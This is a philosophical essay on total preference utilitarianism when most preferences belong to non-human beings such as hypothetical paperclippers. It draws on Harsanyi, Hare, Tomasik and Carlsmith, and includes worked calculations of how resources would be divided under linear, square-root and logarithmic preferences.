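# Total preference utilitarianism when most preferences are not human

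## What does total preference utilitarianism tell us to maximise?

Utilitarianism is a family of moral theories on which the best outcome is the one that contains the most of some good, added up over everyone. Jeremy Bentham and the other classical utilitarians took that good to be happiness. Preference utilitarians take it to be preference satisfaction, which means beings getting what they want. On total preference utilitarianism, the best outcome is the one with the greatest sum of preference satisfaction over all beings, with each preference weighted by its strength.

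The definition of total preference utilitarianism doesn't mention humans, though most writers on the theory have had humans in mind, and sometimes other animals. The universe could contain many aliens or artificial minds whose aims seem pointless to any human. The stock example is the paperclipper, an imagined being whose only aim is for there to be as many paperclips as possible. If paperclippers' preferences make up most of the total, the theory seems to favour a universe full of paperclips. Whether it does, and whether that counts against the theory, depends on what goes into the total.

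### Preferences, satisfied and idealised

A being has a preference when it wants the world to be one way rather than another, even if it can't put this into words. In *Hedonistic vs. Preference Utilitarianism*, Tomasik (2006) gives the example of a mouse in pain. The mouse presumably doesn't think anything like "I wish this pain would stop", but the pain matters to it, and Tomasik counts that as an implicit preference.

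A self-regarding preference is about one's own life or experience, such as wanting to be warm. A world-regarding preference is about something beyond that. For example, a deep ecologist may want a forest to stay untouched even if nobody ever walks there. The paperclipper's preference is entirely world-regarding, because it wants paperclips to exist and would rather a stranger make two than make one itself.

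A preference is satisfied when its object comes about, whether or not the being ever learns of it. Chris Heathwood's *Desire-Fulfillment Theory* explains that this is the standard usage and that it doesn't require any feeling of satisfaction. Tomasik gives the example of a guest who reads a friend's private diary while the friend is in the shower. The guest frustrates the friend's preference even if the friend never finds out. Similarly, a paperclip in a distant galaxy satisfies the paperclipper's preference as fully as one nearby.

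Not every want belongs in the sum, though. Heathwood describes a woman who wants snow in the mountains only because she plans to ski there. She cancels the trip, and then it snows. The snow does not seem to have done her any good, so the usual remedy is to count only what beings want for its own sake.

Preferences based on mistaken beliefs are a harder problem. In *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods*, Harsanyi, an economist who gave the theory much of its modern form, imagines a man with pneumonia. The man asks for one medicine because he wrongly believes it is the best, when a different one would help him. His actual preference is for the useless medicine, but his informed preference, the one he would have if he knew the relevant facts and made full use of them, is for the effective one. Harsanyi thought ethics should be based on informed preferences. An idealised preference is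 similarly what a being would want if it were better informed and had reflected well.

Idealising preferences raises problems. Heathwood reports an objection from the philosopher James Griffin, who might want caviar if he had a trained palate but would not benefit from it now, while he still dislikes it. Tomasik adds that there is more than one way to idealise and that the results may differ a good deal. Heathwood himself thinks that actual desires can account for more cases than people suppose. A man with an unsuspected allergy who eats a slice of cherry pie satisfies one desire but frustrates many later ones, including the desire not to feel sick, so eating the pie is worse for him even if we count only his actual desires.

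Idealising preferences may not remove strange aims either. It corrects errors of fact and reasoning, but the paperclipper may not be making any. It could know everything about human happiness and still want paperclips. Some moral realists (who hold that there are facts about value independent of what anyone wants) expect all minds to agree after enough reflection. If they are right, the problem mostly disappears. The rest of the argument assumes that they might be wrong.

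### The total, written out

In *Utilitarianism and beyond*, Sen and Williams (1982) divide utilitarianism into a view about what makes an outcome good for individuals, a rule for combining those goods by adding them up, and the claim that the right act is the one with the best consequences. The first two parts rank outcomes. The third requires people always to bring about the top-ranked outcome, and someone could accept the ranking but reject this requirement.

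The ranking fits on one line:

V(x) = w₁s₁(x) + w₂s₂(x) + … + wₙsₙ(x)

or, for short, V(x) = Σ wᵢsᵢ(x), with i running from 1 to n.

Here x is a possible outcome, meaning a complete way the world could go, including the parts nobody sees. There are n beings with preferences, and i picks out one of them. The term sᵢ(x) is how fully x satisfies that being's idealised preferences, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (completely). The weight wᵢ is the strength of those preferences, on a scale common to all beings. V(x) is the total, and the best outcome is the one with the highest total.

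Suppose Ana's preferences have strength 2 and Ben's have strength 6. One outcome gives Ana half of what she wants and Ben a third of what he wants, so the total is 2 × ½ + 6 × ⅓ = 3. Another gives Ana everything and Ben nothing, for a total of 2. The theory ranks the first outcome higher, although Ana would rather have the second.

The weight wᵢ measures only how strongly a being wants things, not how important the being is. Two beings with equally strong preferences get the same weight, whatever they are made of and whatever they want. Harsanyi's formula, in his chapter of the volume that Sen and Williams edited, has the same structure, but he builds strength into each person's utility (a number for how highly that person ranks an outcome) and then gives everyone's utility the same coefficient, because different individuals should count equally. He also has a theorem that derives the sum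 from conditions on rational choice.

It is a large assumption that all preferences can be measured on a common scale. Harsanyi defended it for people by supposing that, after allowing for differences in taste and upbringing, their basic psychological reactions are much alike. This defence clearly weakens as minds become less like human ones.

The formula leaves open how to give a single score to a being with many preferences. One way is to add up its separate preferences, weighted by strength. Another is to ask how highly it ranks the outcome as a whole. Heathwood points out that these methods can give different answers about how good a life is, since a person may prefer a life that contains less preference satisfaction.

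The theory also leaves open where to set the zero point. It may seem wrong to give a being whose every preference is frustrated a score of 0 rather than a negative number. If the same beings exist in every outcome, this makes no difference, because subtracting a fixed amount from one being's score in every outcome doesn't change how the outcomes rank. But it can matter a lot when the outcomes differ in who exists. So can the choice between a satisfaction version of the theory, on which satisfied preferences are good in themselves, and an object version, on which the good lies in the things that beings prefer.

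### What the name bundles together

Someone drawn to the theory has made several choices at once, and could have made each of them differently.

Total preference utilitarianism counts preferences rather than pleasure. The two often coincide, since most creatures want to feel good, but they differ in cases like Robert Nozick's experience machine, an imagined device that would give its user a lifetime of blissful illusion. Many people would refuse to plug in. A hedonist, who thinks that only pleasure and pain ultimately matter, must say they are turning down a better life. Harsanyi thought the refusal made sense. He argued that people want actual success and love, and would not settle for falsely believing they had them, even if the illusion felt exactly the same.

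A hedonist can accept that people want things besides pleasure, because this is a claim about psychology and doesn't imply that it is good that they get them. Harsanyi connects what people want to what is good for them through a principle he calls preference autonomy, which holds that the final test of what is good for an individual can only be that individual's own wants. Anyone who accepts this principle and applies it to every sort of being must also accept that paperclips are good for a paperclipper that wants them. A hedonist would count any enjoyment the paperclipper feels but give the paperclips themselves no value.

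Another choice is whether to maximise the total or the average, and the theory's founders disagree about it. R. M. Hare, the Oxford moral philosopher, prefers the total in his chapter of the Sen and Williams volume. Harsanyi, in his, prefers the average, which he thinks gives far better results when a policy affects how many people there will be. Suppose ten beings each contribute 8 to the total, and we add ten more who each contribute 5. The total rises from 80 to 130, while the average falls from 8 to 6.5. For a fixed population, the two rules always rank outcomes the same way, because dividing every total by the same n doesn't change their order. Switching to averages might therefore block a plan to create billions of new paperclippers, but it wouldn't change what the theory recommends when the paperclippers will exist anyway.

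The remaining choice is to include all beings with preferences, not only humans. Hare writes of each "man" affected by an action, and Harsanyi of the members of a society, so neither can easily be read as defending the claims of aliens. Yet nothing in Hare's method obviously limits it to humans. He asks whoever is making a moral judgement to imagine being in each affected party's situation, in turn, with that party's desires. Tomasik takes the wider reading and considers aliens whose overriding goal is to compute as many digits of pi as possible. If that is a clear preference of conscious agents, he says, a preference utilitarian would care to some degree about their achieving it. A defender of the theory could restrict the formula to humans, but would need to justify the restriction.

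### What a being wants and what is good for it

Bob can prefer something that isn't better for him. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith explains the difference using two similar lists. A preference list gives numbers for how much an idealised version of each agent would prefer each possible world. A welfare list gives numbers for how good each world is *for* each being, in the sense of self-interest. The numbers are guaranteed to match only for someone entirely selfish.

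Carlsmith imagines a benefactor who can either send him on a luxury cruise or raise by 5 per cent the chance that humanity one day builds a utopia, which he will never see. He has thought about it clearly and wants the utopia, and he would be very annoyed to get the cruise. Yet on most ordinary ideas of self-interest, the cruise would be better for him. A benefactor trying to maximise welfare would therefore send him on the cruise, while one trying to maximise preference satisfaction would raise the chance of utopia.

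In another of his cases, Sally wants pleasure for herself, and Bob mostly wants pleasure for Sally too. An altruist can give five units of pleasure to each of them, or nine units to Sally alone. The even split produces more total pleasure, ten units rather than nine. But Bob and Sally both prefer that Sally get the nine units, and would still prefer it after reflection. An altruist who picks the even split is therefore the only one of the three who wants it.

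Philosophers disagree about what belongs on the welfare list. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* gives the standard division into hedonist theories, desire theories and objective list theories, the last of which name a set of goods, such as friendship. In the simplest desire theory, whatever satisfies a person's preferences is good for that person, so the welfare list is the same as the preference list. On this view, the distant utopia benefits Carlsmith.

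Total preference utilitarians can say that an outcome is better for containing more satisfied preferences and leave open whether anyone's life goes better as a result. This matters for the paperclipper. A million paperclips in another galaxy satisfy its preference, but it would be odd to insist that its life is now going well, particularly if it never hears of them. Someone who adds up welfare could give those paperclips no value, if their theory of welfare gives weight only to experience or to self-regarding preferences.

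### Where the view comes from

The idea that a person's good consists in getting what they want is old, and for most of its history philosophers brought it up to reject it. Heathwood credits Henry Sidgwick, the Victorian utilitarian, with what may be the first detailed discussion. Sidgwick saw that the idea is more plausible if it refers to what someone would desire if they could perfectly foresee what getting it would be like, but he still did not adopt it.

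Economists began to use desires to assess welfare in the twentieth century, partly for practical reasons. A. C. Pigou still thought that welfare consisted of states of consciousness, but he needed something he could measure, and he could measure desires by what people would pay. Later economists stopped referring to consciousness and assessed welfare by desires alone. Harsanyi turned this into a moral theory in papers of 1953 and 1955. He asked which society a person would choose if they had an equal chance of ending up in anyone's position, and answered that a rational person would choose the one with the highest average utility. Hare reached a similar conclusion from the logic of moral language. He argued that to say someone *ought* to do something is to prescribe it for every situation just like this one, whichever role one occupies in it, and that this means giving equal weight to everyone's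 equal interests.

Peter Singer, whom Hare influenced, was the view's best-known advocate for decades before he gave it up. In an interview, *Twenty Questions*, he recalls that he still considered himself a preference utilitarian, with some doubts, when he and Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek began writing a book on Sidgwick. Her criticisms of the theory and her reply to the experience machine finally persuaded him to abandon it. Their book, *The point of view of the universe* (de Lazari-Radek and Singer, 2014), defends hedonistic utilitarianism.

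Tomasik reports that Singer came to believe that only consciously experienced events matter. Singer's change of mind is not an argument for that view, but if the view is right, paperclips that nobody ever sees add nothing to the value of the world, however badly a distant paperclipper wanted them.

### Adding strengths is different from counting heads

Total preference utilitarianism weighs preferences by strength instead of taking a majority vote. Tomasik imagines a universe with two inhabitants. Chris cares only about building domino towers, and Dorothy cares only about preventing them, twice as strongly. A vote between them would tie, but Dorothy's preference has a weight of 2 and Chris's a weight of 1, so the towers should not be built.

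Suppose we add a second being just like Chris. The tower-builders would now win a vote by two to one, but the sum is tied at 2 against 2. If we add a third, the sum favours them, 3 against 2. The number of beings therefore matters only through the strength of desire each one adds, and one being with a strong enough desire can outweigh many others.

Hare accepted that his theory would require satisfying a Nazi's desire to be rid of Jews if that desire were so intense that it outweighed all the suffering involved. He replied that nobody is ever likely to meet a fanatic on that scale. That may be true of humans, whose desires all work in much the same way, but it is less reassuring about minds that might be built quite differently.

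A non-human majority is a set of non-human beings whose combined preferences outweigh those of humans. A few beings with extremely strong desires could form one, while a trillion with very faint desires might not.

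## How could a non-human majority settle what happens?

Insects vastly outnumber humans, so they may already form a non-human majority if their preferences are strong enough. But the hardest cases for total preference utilitarianism involve beings with one strange aim that could use up all our resources.

### From digits of pi to distant paperclips

Humans have computed trillions of digits of pi, far more than anyone can use, so we share a little of the interest that Tomasik's aliens take in it. But putting that interest ahead of everything else seems strange. Tomasik replies that if we were those aliens we would really care about the digits, and that some things other humans value seem no less absurd to him. He doesn't say how many aliens there are or how much moral weight they have, so we can't tell whether they would outweigh everyone else.

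In *Utilitarianism Meets Egalitarianism*, a post on the forum LessWrong, Garrabrant (2022) asks readers to pretend to be utilitarians who want to satisfy everyone's goals. Anthony DiGiovanni commented that most utilitarians do not want this. He wrote that he would be very surprised if most of them thought they had to create paperclips in a world where 99.99 per cent of agents were paperclippers. He credits the example to Tomasik, though Tomasik's essay on hedonistic and preference utilitarianism has only the aliens and gives no percentage.

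DiGiovanni's explanation was that utilitarians usually add up welfare, not satisfied goals. Caspar Oesterheld replied that philosophers tend to use "utilitarianism" for the hedonistic theory, while people who study social choice (how to combine individual preferences into a collective decision) almost always use it for the preference theory. He said this is because they have a fairly solid way to represent a rational agent's preferences with numbers, but no comparable way to represent pleasure. Garrabrant agreed that he should have said which theory he meant. They were mostly discussing what the word "utilitarian" means, and neither Oesterheld nor Garrabrant denied that a *preference* utilitarian might have to make the paperclips.

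In Carlsmith's version, the paperclippers live in distant star systems. He imagines that he could save human lives, prevent animal suffering and help to build a flourishing future. He then learns that there are so many paperclippers that building paperclip factories would satisfy more preferences in total. The paperclippers will never find out what he did or meet anyone from Earth, but each clip he makes would still count towards the total. Carlsmith would rather not build the factories, and he concludes that maximising total preference satisfaction isn't what he cares about.

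### Leaving out trade and threats

Suppose that 99.99 per cent of agents were paperclippers and were free to act. A human who cared nothing for paperclips might still make some, because the paperclippers might pay for them, return the favour, or punish anyone who melted clips down. In *Reasons to be nice to other value systems*, Tomasik (2015) argues that we should generally help groups with other values when we would give up little by doing so, unless they have been uncooperative towards ours. He thinks this holds even if we don't care about their values at all.

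It may be wise to make paperclips for powerful neighbours, but a hedonist or an egoist could take that advice too, so it is no evidence for total preference utilitarianism. DiGiovanni therefore asks us to control for "game-theoretic" reasons, which depend on how other agents might respond to what we do.

Garrabrant wasn't sure that this request is well defined or makes sense. He didn't say why, but one possible difficulty is that he introduces utilitarianism through a veil of ignorance. As in Harsanyi's choice between societies, you choose as someone who could turn out to be anybody. If you might turn out to be a paperclipper, you have a selfish reason to look after paperclippers. Someone who thinks moral reasons come from choices like this may find it hard to separate morality from bargaining. Considering only agents who never meet may not help, since some philosophers think such agents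 can still have reasons to cooperate.

DiGiovanni said he had no crisp definition and offered a comparison instead. In one world, 99.99 per cent of agents are non-sentient paperclippers, and every agent has equal bargaining power. A second world has the same mix of agents, but all the paperclippers are stuck in a box. On many of the value systems he finds intuitive, we would have a reason to make more clips only in the first world, if in either. He added that he would also care to some extent about making clips for the boxed paperclippers if they felt really sad about the shortage.

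This comparison seems good enough to test the theory. Someone who would make clips only for paperclippers with bargaining power is responding to that power. Total preference utilitarianism, if it counts these paperclippers at all, gives their preferences the same weight in both worlds, because putting them in a box doesn't change what they want or how strongly.

### Dividing one unit of resources

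Suppose the only beings are one human and 9,999 paperclippers, who care only about the total number of paperclips. One unit of resources is divided between them, with a share h going towards what the human wants and the remaining 1 − h becoming paperclips. All the preferences, including the human's, are equally strong.

Start with linear preferences, where satisfaction rises in proportion to resources. The total is

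V = 9,999(1 − h) + h = 9,999 − 9,998h.

Anything we give the human lowers the total, so everything should go to clips. If the human's preference is k times as strong as a paperclipper's, the total becomes 9,999(1 − h) + kh. The human should still get nothing if k is less than 9,999, and everything if k is more. If k is exactly 9,999, every division is equally good, so even then the theory doesn't require a compromise.

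The usual paperclipper has linear preferences, meaning that its thousandth clip matters to it as much as its first. The LessWrong article *Paperclip maximizer* describes an agent that always prefers the action it expects to lead to more paperclips. An agent that goes by the expected number of clips would be indifferent between 100 clips for certain and an even chance of 200 or none. Human preferences are rarely linear, since a second house usually matters less to someone than the first.

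We can represent wants that level off by using square roots:

V = 9,999√(1 − h) + √h.

The total is highest when moving a tiny amount of resources in either direction makes no difference to it. At that point, 9,999/(2√(1 − h)) = 1/(2√h), so (1 − h)/h = 9,999². The human's share is 1/99,980,002, or about one part in 100 million. The human gets something because the first small amount of resources matters a great deal to someone who has nothing. But the share shrinks with the square of the number of paperclippers, so doubling their number would cut it to about a quarter.

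Logarithmic preferences level off faster:

V = 9,999 ln(1 − h) + ln h.

At the best division, (1 − h)/h is now 9,999, so the human's share, h, is 1/10,000 of the resources. "Equally strong" here means that doubling the resources devoted to a being's aim is worth the same whichever being it is. The logarithm of a share falls without limit as the share approaches zero, so it doesn't fit on a scale from 0 to 1, and a division that leaves the human with nothing can never be the best one.

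The Nash bargaining solution, which Garrabrant's post defends, uses the same formula. With equal weights for all parties, it picks the outcome with the highest sum of the *logarithms* of everyone's utilities. If the human and the paperclippers all have linear preferences, and each gets a utility of zero if they can't agree, the Nash solution gives the human one part in 10,000, while total preference utilitarianism gives the human nothing. The human could therefore do better by negotiating than by relying on a perfectly impartial preference utilitarian.

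A small share may still be plenty. If the unit of resources is a galaxy of 100 billion stars, the human gets about 1,000 stars with square-root preferences and 10 million with logarithmic ones.

A minority also does better when it wants little. Suppose the human wants only one star, but wants it as strongly as a paperclipper wants the whole galaxy turned into clips. If the star is spared, each paperclipper loses only one part in 100 billion of what it wants, even if its preferences are linear. The 9,999 paperclippers together lose about one ten-millionth of what the human gains, so the human should get the star. It would take more than 100 billion paperclippers to reverse this.

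In Carlsmith's case, it also matters how many clips the distant paperclippers already have. Suppose they have already turned other galaxies into clips, and they want each further clip less than the last. With logarithmic preferences, the human should keep our whole unit once the paperclippers have used up 9,999 units of the same size elsewhere. With square-root preferences, the paperclippers would need to have used about 100 million. If their preferences are linear, their existing clips make no difference, because they want the next one just as much.

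### Why a shared aim makes numbers count

Now suppose that each being wants resources only for itself. Each paperclipper wants clips for its own collection and doesn't care about anyone else's. With square-root preferences, the total is

V = √x₁ + √x₂ + … + √x₁₀,₀₀₀,

where each x is one being's share and the shares add up to 1. The total is highest when everyone gets the same, so the human receives one part in 10,000. This is about 10,000 times as much as before, although there are just as many paperclippers and their preferences are just as strong.

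The change is even greater with linear preferences. If they are all equally strong, every way of dividing the resources gives the same total. If the human's preference is even slightly stronger than anyone else's, the human should get everything, whereas it had to be more than 9,999 times as strong when the paperclippers shared an aim.

| Equally strong preferences | Human's share when all paperclippers want clips to exist | Human's share when each being wants resources for itself |
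|---|---|---|
| Linear | Nothing | Any share gives the same total |
| Square root | About 1 in 100 million | 1 in 10,000 |
| Logarithmic | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 |

A clip satisfies only one paperclipper if each wants its own collection, but it satisfies all 9,999 if they simply want clips to exist. Economists call a good non-rival if one person's use of it leaves just as much for others, as with the light from a lighthouse. A shared aim works the same way, so each clip counts for more when more paperclippers share the aim.

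Whether Tomasik's aliens share an aim depends on exactly what they want. If they want somebody to compute the digits of pi, one large computer can serve the whole species. If each alien wants to do the computing itself, they will compete for computers much as people compete for houses.

A non-human majority can also lose because its members want different things. Suppose that two humans share an aim, 9,998 aliens each want a different monument, and all of them have equally strong, linear preferences. Resources spent on the humans' aim satisfy two beings, while resources spent on any one monument satisfy only one. Everything should therefore go to the humans' aim, even though the humans make up only 0.02 per cent of the population and the aliens' preferences are far stronger in total.

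Counting one paperclip 9,999 times may seem like cheating. Tomasik raises a similar worry about altruism. If everyone cared about everyone else, helping everyone would be good for each person mainly because of what it did for other people. He finds this weird, but suggests it may seem weird only because most of us reserve much of our concern for ourselves. Paperclippers reserve none of their concern for themselves. A preference utilitarian can reply that each paperclipper's preference counts only once, and that one clip satisfies many of them. That reply is consistent, but it means that beings who care about the world at large have a great advantage over beings who mostly want to get on with their own lives.

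The size of this advantage depends on how many people are on the losing side. Ten humans and 99,990 paperclippers are in the same ratio as before. If they all have square-root preferences and the humans share an aim, about one part in 100 million should go towards it. If each human wants something different, the ten should get only about one part in a billion in total.

### Serving a majority and putting it in charge

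Paperclippers want a world full of paperclips, no matter who runs it. The paperclippers in DiGiovanni's box have no power, but a preference utilitarian who counts their preferences should still make clips for them. A paperclipper could also have power without being in the majority. Suppose one paperclipper conquers a galaxy with 9,999 human inhabitants and fills it with simple automatic factories. It controls everything but adds only one preference to the sum. If the humans share some other aim and each want it just as strongly, preference utilitarianism implies that the paperclipper should stop making clips.

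Tomasik considers weighting each being's preferences by its bargaining power. He rejects this because vast numbers of animals and future beings would get only what powerful people happened to give them. If preferences are weighted by their strength instead, a being's power adds no weight to its preferences. Power then affects the total through what its holders do with it and how much anyone wants it for its own sake.

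According to *Paperclip maximizer*, paperclippers seek matter and energy in order to make more clips. They want control only as a means to an end, so giving it to them adds nothing to total preference satisfaction unless it leads to a better outcome.

Total preference satisfaction would often be higher with paperclippers in charge, if they are better at making clips than we are. In the earlier example, there are 9,999 paperclippers and one human, all with square-root preferences. A human ruler who divided the resources perfectly would achieve a total of about 9,999.00005, slightly more than the 9,999 paperclippers would achieve by turning everything into clips. But if the paperclippers could make over about one part in 100 million more clips from the same resources, the total would be higher with them in charge. A human ruler might also divide the resources imperfectly, and one who kept half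 would reduce the total to about 7,071.

With linear preferences, any advantage the paperclippers have in making clips is enough to favour their rule. If preferences are logarithmic and the paperclippers would leave the human with nothing, that advantage isn't enough, however large it is. A preference utilitarian would then want a ruler who served the majority but set something aside for the human.

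Another reason not to hand over control is that future beings may change the balance of preferences. *Paperclip maximizer* points out that such an agent wouldn't change its aim even if it could, because it would expect the change to lead to fewer clips. Paperclippers in power might therefore go on making clips long after they had stopped being a majority. If a million beings with a different shared aim came into existence later, their preferences would also count toward the total, but rulers who care only about paperclips would ignore them. A ruler who could change course when the balance changed would be better. This is a reason against giving permanent control to any group with a fixed aim, including a group of humans.

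Some beings want to govern for its own sake. Many people would object to being ruled by outsiders, even if the outsiders gave them everything else they wanted. If an alien majority felt this way, putting it in charge would directly satisfy a preference, which we would have to weigh against the humans' desire to govern themselves. A paperclipper, which wants only paperclips, would not object to human rule as long as the humans made at least as many paperclips as it would.

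## Should alien preferences count as much as ours?

Suppose a human ruler refuses to turn the galaxy into paperclips, even though doing so would satisfy the most preferences. The ruler might be favouring humans, giving their preferences extra weight because humans hold them. Or the ruler might be favouring human values, treating the things most humans care about, such as friendship and music, as better than paperclips, regardless of who wants them.

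Favouring humans and favouring human values usually lead to the same choice, but not always. Suppose a human wants only paperclips and an alien wants only music. Their preferences are equally strong, and we can satisfy only one of them. Someone who favours humans would make the paperclips, while someone who favours human values would make the music. The two choices are equally good according to total preference utilitarianism.

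In the formula V(x) = Σ wᵢsᵢ(x), favouring humans means raising the weight wᵢ of every being that is human. Favouring human values means adding a new term:

V(x) = Σ wᵢsᵢ(x) + g(x),

where g(x) is how much friendship, music and so on the outcome contains, whether or not anyone wants them there. An argument for counting aliens equally may work against one kind of favouritism and not the other.

### Chris, Dorothy and the dominoes

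Tomasik's example of Chris and Dorothy, who disagree about domino towers, comes at the end of an argument for preference utilitarianism. The argument starts with a universe of stars and desolate planets, where he finds it intuitive that nothing matters, because nobody is around to care. Then he adds Chris, who believes that building towers is his one ethical obligation. Since this is the only ethical principle that exists, Tomasik thinks there is a "quasi-universal" sense in which Chris ought to build them. Next he adds Dorothy, whose opposing belief is twice as strong, so in some sense it "exists" twice as much and deserves twice the consideration. If we treat any finite number of beings this way, we get preference utilitarianism.

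If this argument works, it rules out both kinds of favouritism. Chris's species makes no difference, and dominoes matter only because he cares about them.

But someone who favours human values may not share Tomasik's initial intuition that nothing matters in the empty universe. They may think that a beautiful planet is better than an ugly one even if nobody ever sees either.

Other people will object to the step where Dorothy arrives. While Chris was alone, his view was universal because nobody disagreed with it. With two views, perhaps neither is universal. We could say only that the towers are right according to Chris and wrong according to Dorothy. To get a sum, Tomasik must also assume that conflicting views combine by addition, with stronger ones counting for more. This is a natural way to settle a dispute, but it doesn't follow from the fact that both views exist.

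Chris also thinks of his towers as a duty, whereas a paperclipper may simply want paperclips. Tomasik does not think this matters, since he counts the implicit preference of a mouse in pain. He thinks our concern for others comes from recognising that their wishes exist and matter.

### Wanting others to respect our own strange aims

Another of Tomasik's arguments starts from the golden rule, which tells us to treat others as we would want them to treat us. He wants other people to help him with what he cares about most, which isn't always what would make him happiest. Someone who only wanted to make him happy, he says, might wipe his brain of its concern for suffering and fill him with drugs. He wouldn't want that, so he thinks he should help other beings get what they really care about, even when it has nothing to do with happiness.

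The argument is more persuasive if we imagine that our own preferences are the strange ones. An alien who cares only about the digits of pi may see no more point in a violin than we see in pi's quadrillionth digit. We would still want the alien to leave our violins alone, and perhaps to help us make some. When a friend told Tomasik that he couldn't see the value in something that produces no feeling, Tomasik replied that it might have no value to the friend but it did to the other agent.

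This counts strongly against giving others only what we value ourselves. It also counts against favouring humans, if the "others" in the golden rule include aliens.

Tomasik later noticed that the argument is slightly circular. How you *would have* others treat you means how you prefer them to treat you, so the rule already presupposes that preferences are what count. A hedonist could instead adopt a rule that Tomasik shortens to "Improve others' hedonic well-being." He still thinks the preference version is simpler and more general, because it requires respecting preferences whatever they are for.

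It is also unclear whether the golden rule implies adding up preferences. I might want aliens to leave my violins alone without wanting them to give up everything they care about whenever humans outnumber them. If so, the golden rule implies that I should give aliens some help, but I need not give them the whole galaxy. Tomasik himself, discussing which beings we should create, suggested that he might spend a quarter of his time and effort on a fully preference-utilitarian view and the rest on what he wants.

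### If no value stands above all wills

If there are no facts about value apart from what beings want, then no fact makes the friendship we want better than the clips a paperclipper wants, and we can't tell a well-informed paperclipper that it has made a mistake. If we fill the galaxy with things we like, we seem to be imposing our will on the majority, and our only defence of our values is that they are ours. Counting everyone's preferences equally looks like the way to avoid this.

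An essay on the website Reducing Suffering takes a similar view of machines that people might build to act morally. It rejects the idea of discoverable moral facts and proposes looking for basic assumptions that everyone could accept. It concludes that a machine's morality should not depend only on what its developers want.

The essay also answers a common objection to ethical systems, which people often reject because a machine that followed them strictly would bring about something nobody wants, such as a dictatorship or a life so happy that it is boring. A preference utilitarian machine wouldn't do this, because no preference would count in favor of something nobody wants. But this doesn't protect humans if 9,999 of every 10,000 beings are paperclippers, because nearly everybody would then want a galaxy of paperclips. The essay accepts that people's wish to rule themselves could be outweighed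 by the more important preferences of others, including foreigners, children and animals.

Even if no will has special authority, it doesn't follow that all wills have equal authority. Perhaps none has any. Some beings want impartiality and others don't, and a paperclipper has no use for it except when it leads to more paperclips. If no value has authority over every will, then neither does impartiality. Carlsmith worries about imposing his will, but he still chooses to act on his own values.

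This argument works against people who claim that human values have special authority, but not against someone who wants there to be music and admits that this preference has no such authority. It also doesn't refute moral realists, who can reply that paperclippers may be wrong about what is valuable. But realists can't assume that humans are right. If an alien majority understood value better than we do, realists would have a reason to defer to it regardless of its size.

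### What Harsanyi's theorem proves

Harsanyi's 1955 aggregation theorem is the best-known mathematical argument for adding up preferences. It concerns gambles, meaning choices whose outcomes depend on chance. As Tomasik mentions, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern had shown that if someone's preferences among gambles meet four conditions, we can assign each outcome a number, called its utility, so that the person always prefers the gamble with the higher expected utility. A gamble's expected utility is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities.

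The conditions are that the person can compare any two gambles, that their preferences don't form a cycle, that no outcome is so good or so bad that even a tiny chance of it outweighs everything else, and that replacing one prize in a gamble with a better one makes the gamble better.

Harsanyi's theorem has three premises:

- Each being's preferences among gambles meet the von Neumann–Morgenstern conditions, so being i has a utility uᵢ(x) for each outcome x.
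- The overall ranking of gambles, from morally worse to morally better, meets the same conditions, so it too has a utility, W(x).
- If every being is indifferent between two gambles, they are equally good overall.

Everyone also has to agree on the probabilities, and the same beings must exist whatever happens. It follows that

W(x) = a₁u₁(x) + a₂u₂(x) + … + aₙuₙ(x) + b,

where the a's are fixed weights and b is a constant that makes no difference to the ranking. In other words, the overall ranking has to go by a weighted sum.

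Suppose there is one human and one paperclipper, each with linear preferences. We can split the galaxy evenly between them or toss a fair coin for all of it. Each is indifferent between these options, because half for certain has the same expected utility as a 50 per cent chance of everything. The premise about indifference then implies that the split and the coin toss are equally good overall. The premise about the overall ranking implies that the coin toss is worth the average of its two possible results. So the even split must also be worth the average of giving the human everything and giving the paperclipper everything. The same reasoning with a weighted coin gives the value of any other split. The total therefore changes linearly as we move resources from one party to the other, as it does in a weighted sum.

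This means that an even split can never be better than both extremes. Anyone who thinks it is better, because sharing is fairer, has to reject one of the premises, usually the one about the overall ranking. In 1967 the economist Peter Diamond argued that when only one of two people can have something, tossing a coin for it may be better than handing it to either of them, because the toss gives both a chance. The Nash bargaining solution also scores the coin toss above either of its possible results, so it violates the condition about replacing one prize with another.

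### What the theorem leaves open

Harsanyi's theorem does not determine how much weight each individual's utility should get. Utility has no natural scale, just as temperature can be measured in Celsius or Fahrenheit. If we multiply all of the human's utilities by 20,000, they still represent the same preferences. Giving everyone a weight of 1 therefore means nothing without a common scale, which the theorem doesn't provide.

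Someone who favours humans can accept all of Harsanyi's theorem. Suppose we can compare preferences on a common scale, and that one human and 9,999 paperclippers with a shared aim all have equally strong, linear preferences. If the human has a weight of 20,000 and each paperclipper has a weight of 1, the human should get everything, because the paperclippers' combined weight is only 9,999. This weighting satisfies all of Harsanyi's premises. He weighted everyone equally because of a moral principle that he added to the mathematics.

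The premises as I have stated them even allow zero or negative weights. Most versions of the theorem rule this out by adding the premise that if some beings prefer one gamble and nobody prefers the other, the one they prefer is better. Then every weight must be positive, but it can be as small as we like.

The theorem is much more restrictive about human values. Suppose that two outcomes differ only in whether a valley is beautiful, and that no being cares either way. The premise about indifference implies that these outcomes are equally good, so the extra term g(x) can't give the valley's beauty any value of its own. Beauty can count only through the weight of those who want it. But the theorem assumes that premise, and anyone who thinks beauty matters even if nobody wants it will reject the assumption.

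The theorem also doesn't determine whose preferences to include in the sum. We have to choose the n beings before we apply it, and the result is a weighted sum of their preferences, whether we chose only humans or included paperclippers.

The choice of whose preferences to count can matter more than anything else. Tomasik describes a natural way to settle moral disagreements, which is to average two people's values and then include more and more people. He notes that this doesn't tell us whom to include. For example, he thinks that less wild nature would mean less suffering, while conservationists value nature for itself, and the average of their views would be somewhere in the middle. If we also count the animals that predators eat alive, he thinks their preferences would make the conservationists' negligible. The conservationists may then complain that he has rigged the procedure.

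There is at least some reason to count alien preferences. Suppose we could turn scrap metal on a dead moon into paperclips without giving anything up, and no human cares what happens to the scrap. If we counted only human preferences, making the clips would be neither better nor worse than leaving the scrap alone. Most people would probably think it slightly better to make them, at least if the paperclippers are the sort of beings whose preferences can matter. That judgment requires giving paperclippers' preferences some weight, but a millionth of the weight we give a human's would be enough.

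### Choosing without knowing who you will be

The veil of ignorance seems to supply the equal weights that the theorem lacks. If you are equally likely to turn out to be the one human or any of the 9,999 paperclippers, your expected satisfaction with linear preferences is

(1/10,000) × h + (9,999/10,000) × (1 − h),

where h is the human's share of the resources. This is the total from before, divided by 10,000, so you should choose to turn everything into clips.

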